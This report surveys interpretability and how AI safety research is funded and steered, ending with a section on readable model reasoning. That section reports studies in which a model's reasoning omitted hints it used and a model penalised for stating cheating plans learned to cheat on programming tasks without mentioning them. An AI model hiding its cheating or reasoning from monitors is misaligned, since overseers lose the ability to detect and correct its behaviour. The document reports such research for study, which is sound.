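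| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15.0 |
| Second sparse model | 9.6 |
| Dense version of the second model | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4 |

Sparsity made weights much easier to describe, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still had no reliable rule. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The figures for dense models don't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron's role can be clear even if it depends on thousands of weights that mean little individually.

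### Is mechanistic interpretability post-hoc explanation?

Reading a network from the inside is post-hoc by the usual definition, because researchers study a network that someone has already trained. Bau classifies even the reading of the 1986 weights as post-hoc interpretation. Oh defines post-hoc methods as those that use an additional function to approximate the model. Sparse autoencoders and the transcoders used in circuit tracing are such functions. They approximate the inside of a network, as TREPAN's tree approximated a network's outputs, so Rudin's objection that users cannot tell where an explanation is wrong applies to them too. The proofs Oh cites about how much computation faithful explanations require also apply to the search for concise circuits, so a general guarantee is unlikely.

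Mechanistic work arguably belongs in a class of its own because it makes claims about intermediate steps, which researchers can test by changing those steps. LIME shows which words mattered to an answer, but not how the model got from those words to the answer. The Dallas graph implied that changing "Texas" in the middle of the computation would change the answer, and the bracket circuit implied a failure that nobody had yet observed. Work on individual neurons also doesn't need a separate function to approximate the model, because the neurons are part of the model itself. The English description of a neuron is still an approximation, but anyone with access to the network can check it.

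Reading a network from the inside is a post hoc method, since it happens after training and the network's builders never had to make it readable. How far to trust the result depends on whether someone has changed the part in question and got the predicted effect. Weight-sparse models fall between interpretable-by-design models and post hoc explanation, because their builders restrict the weights in advance but still have to find out afterwards what the neurons do. When Gao and colleagues train such a model to imitate a dense one, it serves as a surrogate for that model. In an early trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark.

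## How AI safety research agendas are set

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. Funders, companies and researchers set its research agenda through many separate choices about which work to fund or pursue. For example, a weight-sparse network costs at least 100 times as much to run as an ordinary one of the same ability, so research on such networks continues only if someone pays for it without expecting a product.

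The history of interpretability suggests how AI safety research agendas might be set. Researchers would mostly study the models that companies sell, prefer problems where they can score progress, and favour methods that leave the product unchanged. Lawmakers would ask for what the field can already supply. We can check these four inferences against what the field does now.

### Who pays for safety research

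AI companies do much of the safety research themselves and rarely disclose what they spend on it. The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and the training of new researchers. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

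Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for just over half the total. The OpenAI Foundation comes next with an estimated $250 million, followed by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy with $200 million. The total is rough because some funders give to each other, several figures are guesses, and the money also pays for policy work.

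Government programmes are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million for 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some of that money comes from companies, including £5.6 million that OpenAI pledged, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* records. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also paid into the AI Safety Fund, a pool of just over $10 million. The fund will spend what remains on narrowly scoped projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

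Very few people decide where philanthropic money for AI safety goes. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 75 people working on AI, including support staff. One of them wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If these grantmakers share a blind spot, much of the field will probably have it too.

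Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, is tied to AI, so a crash in AI companies' value would also shrink safety budgets. When Coefficient Giving invests in an AI company, it normally donates the shares to a malaria charity to avoid having a stake in companies its policy work might affect.

### What the companies publish

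Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to one topic.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what happens inside a network | 19 |
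| Robustness | Improve behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain resources | 3 |
| Honesty | Make models report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems with guarantees from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create misbehaving models on purpose, to study them | 1 |
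| Multi-agent safety | Study risks when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Control | Limit the harm that an untrustworthy model can do | 0 |

Of the 80 papers, 50 are about human feedback or interpretability. The count covers only published papers, and companies have good reason to keep some robustness work private, since it could help attackers. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the topic may rank high more because of one company's history than because of incentives all three share. Interpretability is also popular at the three main machine learning conferences, where it overtook robustness to hostile inputs in 2023 and accounts for more of the safety papers accepted since 2019 than any other topic.

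The company count is also more than two years old, and papers now cover less of the companies' work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* notes that much of the safety research OpenAI publishes is in system cards, the long reports it releases with new models.

### What funders and laws ask for

Funders publish calls for proposals that describe the work they want. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas and marked eight as favourites. These included finding inputs that make a model misbehave, testing whether models fake good behaviour during training, and using interpretability for practical tasks. It discouraged applications in three areas, one of which was designing more transparent kinds of language model. It admitted that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

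The foundation Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million in 2026. Its paper *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets three aims: predicting how the most capable models will go wrong, finding tests and remedies that still work in new conditions, and overseeing systems that outperform their supervisors or interact with each other.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a programme for American universities, run jointly with the National Science Foundation, on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA justifies the public funding by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", although eight leading AI companies helped choose the problems at a workshop with its officials in January 2026. The programme goes further than DARPA's first explanation programme by asking researchers to show which internal mechanisms cause a decision.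 DARPA also warns that automatic explanations could be fluent but unfaithful.

New laws mostly require companies to document and report what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act adds a 72-hour deadline for those reports from January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies had also promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

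### Studying the models on sale

Dotan and Milli argue that after 2012, researchers committed to neural networks chose problems and remedies that suited those networks. Safety funders made a similar commitment early. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a January 2022 deadline, offered up to $1 million per project, but only for work with deep learning systems. Most of the areas in the 2025 call concern large language models, and Schmidt Sciences frames all three of its aims around frontier AI.

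Company funding may strengthen the tendency. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded AI papers receive more citations and increasingly cite each other. The finding covers AI research in general and doesn't show that the funding caused the citations, because companies may fund researchers whom others would have cited anyway.

Some researchers want to build different systems instead. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a design with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof before the system acts. For an AI that controlled an insulin pump, the world model would predict how each dose changes the patient's blood sugar, and the statement might be that blood sugar must not fall below a certain level. The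 pump would give a dose only after the verifier had confirmed that the risk of a dangerous fall was, say, below one in a million. The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is, and nobody has an accurate mathematical model of most of what people want AI to do. Britain's research agency ARIA pays for work in this direction, and its *Funded projects* lists teams in formal verification and related mathematics.

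Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed another alternative in 2025, called "Scientist AI". It would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but have no goals and take no actions. It could also review each action a commercial AI agent was about to take, estimate the chance of serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

The usual objection to such proposals is that a safer design would arrive too late to protect anyone. Coefficient Giving's head of AI grants thinks that AI could transform the world within a few years, and companies would get there with the kind of model they already sell. In its notes to applicants, Coefficient Giving says that running thorough experiments on today's language models is usually more sensible than theorising about them, except on questions that experiments cannot settle.

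The case for studying black boxes is stronger for language models than for lending models. A lender could replace a neural network with a scorecard and lose little accuracy, so a researcher who studied only networks was ignoring a real alternative. Nobody has an interpretable model that can do a language model's work. Safety researchers do study what companies sell, but most would probably do so even if no funder encouraged it. The history of deep learning still gives reason for concern, because if alternatives get little money while they are behind, they will stay behind, and nobody will find out how good they could have become.

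### Problems with a score

Benchmarks drew machine learning researchers towards problems where anyone could measure progress, and especially, according to *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, towards accuracy on commercial tasks. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024), the safety researcher John Wentworth compared his own field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that researchers choose problems they can make visible progress on, even when solving them would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because funders and newcomers reward visible progress.

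Google DeepMind's interpretability team partly supported this charge when it regretted the year it had spent improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders. Funders nevertheless want scores as a way to measure progress. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving complained that interpretability researchers had not agreed on such a measure, and offered to pay for benchmarks that would set clear targets.

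A target also determines which methods look good. In one existing benchmark, researchers build networks that carry out a known algorithm, with each step in a separate part of the network. A method scores well if it recovers the algorithm, but it gets no credit for being able to disentangle two steps within one part, as it might have to in a real model. Coefficient Giving pointed out this flaw and asked applicants to leave more of the structure to the network.

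Other evidence goes against the inference. Companies published 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability while the field had no accepted score for it. Coefficient Giving discouraged proposals for more transparent models partly because the topic had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". If that is right, too many researchers wanted to work on a hard problem with no score, which is the opposite of Wentworth's complaint.

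Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant also went to theory. In 2026 it gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that plans to use AI systems to help develop a mathematical theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution argues that theory offers more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing". The grant weakens the claim about scores, but it fits a wider claim that funders favour work that can be checked, because a computer can verify a proof even though a proof has no score. The areas that Open Philanthropy discouraged still include questions that nobody knows how to check, such as which risks matter most.

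Funders are also more suspicious of scores than DARPA was in 1987. In the AI Forge document, DARPA warns that today's fixed benchmarks do not predict how AI agents will perform in real use, and that capable agents may learn to recognise a test. Schmidt Sciences wants evaluations that remain valid even when developers train their models to pass them. The speech recognisers that DARPA scored by word error rate could not detect a test and perform better on it.

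### Leaving the product alone

Post-hoc explanation spread partly because a company could add it without changing its model. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a form of interpretability with the same advantage. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued that developers cannot rule out deception by looking only at a model's answers, and that models were becoming powerful faster than people were learning to understand them. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that could detect most of a model's problems by 2027. A company could train its model as usual, scan it, and correct what it found. Amodei also mentioned a commercial benefit, since companies cannot use an opaque model where the law requires an explanation, as it does for mortgage decisions.

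Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a few weeks later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of work had produced few practical results, and that it might be impossible to compress a model with a terabyte of weights into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommended studying broad patterns in a network's activity instead of its smallest parts. This method also leaves the model as it is, so the dispute is over how to examine a finished network, not whether to build a different one.

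The compression argument is a strong objection to seeking a complete explanation of a model, and Anthropic's own team has since stopped making that its main aim. The argument is much weaker against narrow questions. For example, researchers used a single direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to change how often the model treated a situation as a test.

Funders' wording also favours methods that don't make a system less useful. DARPA wants secure enclosures for AI agents "without degrading mission effectiveness", and it sets a similar condition for systems that correct an agent while it works. Coefficient Giving required applicants proposing more transparent designs to plan a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small model. Even so, it discouraged such applications and said it might lack the expertise to recognise a good one.

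The paper counts, however, contradict the simple form of this inference. Human feedback, the largest topic, changes the product more than almost anything else. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives more answers like the preferred ones. Companies adopted this method because it made chatbots far more helpful as well as better behaved. Control leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds monitors and restrictions around it, yet the three companies had published no papers on control.

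Safety methods seem to spread when they do not make the product less useful. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to do little about power-seeking because a model that avoids gaining resources or pursuing goals persistently may also be worse at tasks such as running a supply chain. The count probably found no control research because the paper that named the topic appeared in December 2023, only seven months before the count ended. By 2026, control was one of AI Forge's main subjects, and Coefficient Giving had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, the group that started control research.

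This version is also harder to count as a criticism. Weight-sparse networks may have attracted little investment because they cost too much, which is a sound reason to prefer something else. The inference would matter most for a restriction that cost little and greatly improved safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers both how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that would not attempt them, which at least leaves room for someone to find such a restriction.

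### Laws and the methods already available

American lenders could comply with rules requiring them to explain credit refusals because their scorecards already supplied the reasons. The new AI laws similarly build on existing practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by 2024, before California required them, and aviation and finance already use incident reports and audits. No developer could explain how its model reaches an answer, and neither the California nor the New York law requires it.

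Companies can influence which safety methods become available. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a company may prefer to develop safety evaluations itself, so that regulators adopt tests that suit it. They also suggest that better interpretability methods might lead governments to require their use, which gives a company that dislikes regulation a perverse incentive to hold back from developing them. But if the company expects such rules anyway, it has a reason to develop the methods before its competitors do.

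Some laws have come before the methods needed to meet them, leaving researchers or companies to develop those methods. European lawmakers adopted the GDPR in 2016, and a year later Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to give people what the regulation seemed to promise. The EU's AI Act required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them before standards bodies had settled what an evaluation should include. Illinois will require audits of frontier models from 2028, and auditors have until then to work out how to judge them.

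Lawmakers also have a good reason not to ask for too much. If a law demanded proof from inside the network that a model is honest, companies would have to submit something, even if it proved nothing, and the tests of saliency maps show that a meaningless explanation can look convincing. The history therefore suggests that laws tend to start from existing practice but can push it further when they set a deadline and leave the method open.

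### Arguing from one case

These inferences come from the history of one field, interpretability, so that history naturally fits them. Someone who started from another field might have drawn different lessons. Cryptographers, for example, usually trust an encryption method only after outsiders have spent years trying to break it, and governments have run public contests to choose standards, so openness became a condition of success there.

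The test is also less independent than it looks, because mechanistic interpretability belongs both to the history that suggested the inferences and to the safety research that is supposed to confirm them. The Google DeepMind team's regret about chasing a reconstruction score is part of that same history. The evidence from human feedback, control and AI legislation is more independent, and the inferences needed the most correction in those areas.

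All four inferences assume that money and incentives direct researchers. But *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Coefficient Giving says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that large gaps remain mainly because it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. Both Altman and Coefficient Giving have an interest in saying this, since it shifts responsibility for the gaps to others. People also tend not to propose work that they expect a funder to reject or that no university trains them to do.

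Safety funders also have different aims from earlier funders. FICO and Netflix paid for better predictions, whereas Coefficient Giving wants to prevent a catastrophe and says it puts this above giving out money. It can fund work that the market neglects, and in 2026 it has far more money to do so than anyone had in the 1990s.

### Reasoning that people can read

Current language models provide a better test, because their case is still undecided. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers encouraged this to make the answers more accurate, not as a safety feature, but it also lets a person or another model read the text and look for signs of misbehaviour.

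The text a language model writes as it reasons matters because the model can work out only a limited amount in each pass through its network. Each pass produces one token, so for a long problem the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Coefficient Giving noted in its 2025 call that some models with this ability performed well despite being fairly small, which suggested that part of their reasoning had moved from the network into the text.

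A model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer, so the reasoning is more than a post-hoc explanation. But some of the computation still happens inside the network, and the text may leave it out, so it shows less than a scorecard does. Anthropic tested for such omissions in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences still listed the question of when people can trust such text for monitoring as open.

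Training can also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor could catch a model cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, where the model often stated its plan to cheat. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning them. A company that trains its model to produce reasoning that looks good may therefore become less able to detect cheating by reading it.

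The pursuit of efficiency could also make models' reasoning unreadable. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, because 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. The internal state from which the model picks that token might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, and most of that is lost when the model writes the token. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a model could skip the words and feed its internal state straight back into the next pass, which made its intermediate steps lists of numbers that nobody could read. Their small model did better on some logic puzzles, with fewer steps, but worse on school mathematics.

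If methods spread only when they do not make the product less useful, companies will keep readable reasoning only until a hidden form is clearly better. They have some reasons to keep it, since engineers use the text to find mistakes and customers may want to see it, much as Hoadley's lenders insisted on scorecards they could interpret. But readable reasoning may already be losing part of its advantage, since Anthropic's interpretability team reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing anything out.

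Some funders have tried to influence how models reason before commercial pressure determines it. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving offered to fund models that are very weak in a single pass but much stronger when they reason in words, and it asked applicants to push this further than companies already had reason to. One of its favoured topics was the risk that models will hide meanings in ordinary-looking text. California's and New York's laws do not require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, so each company can decide when to stop doing so.
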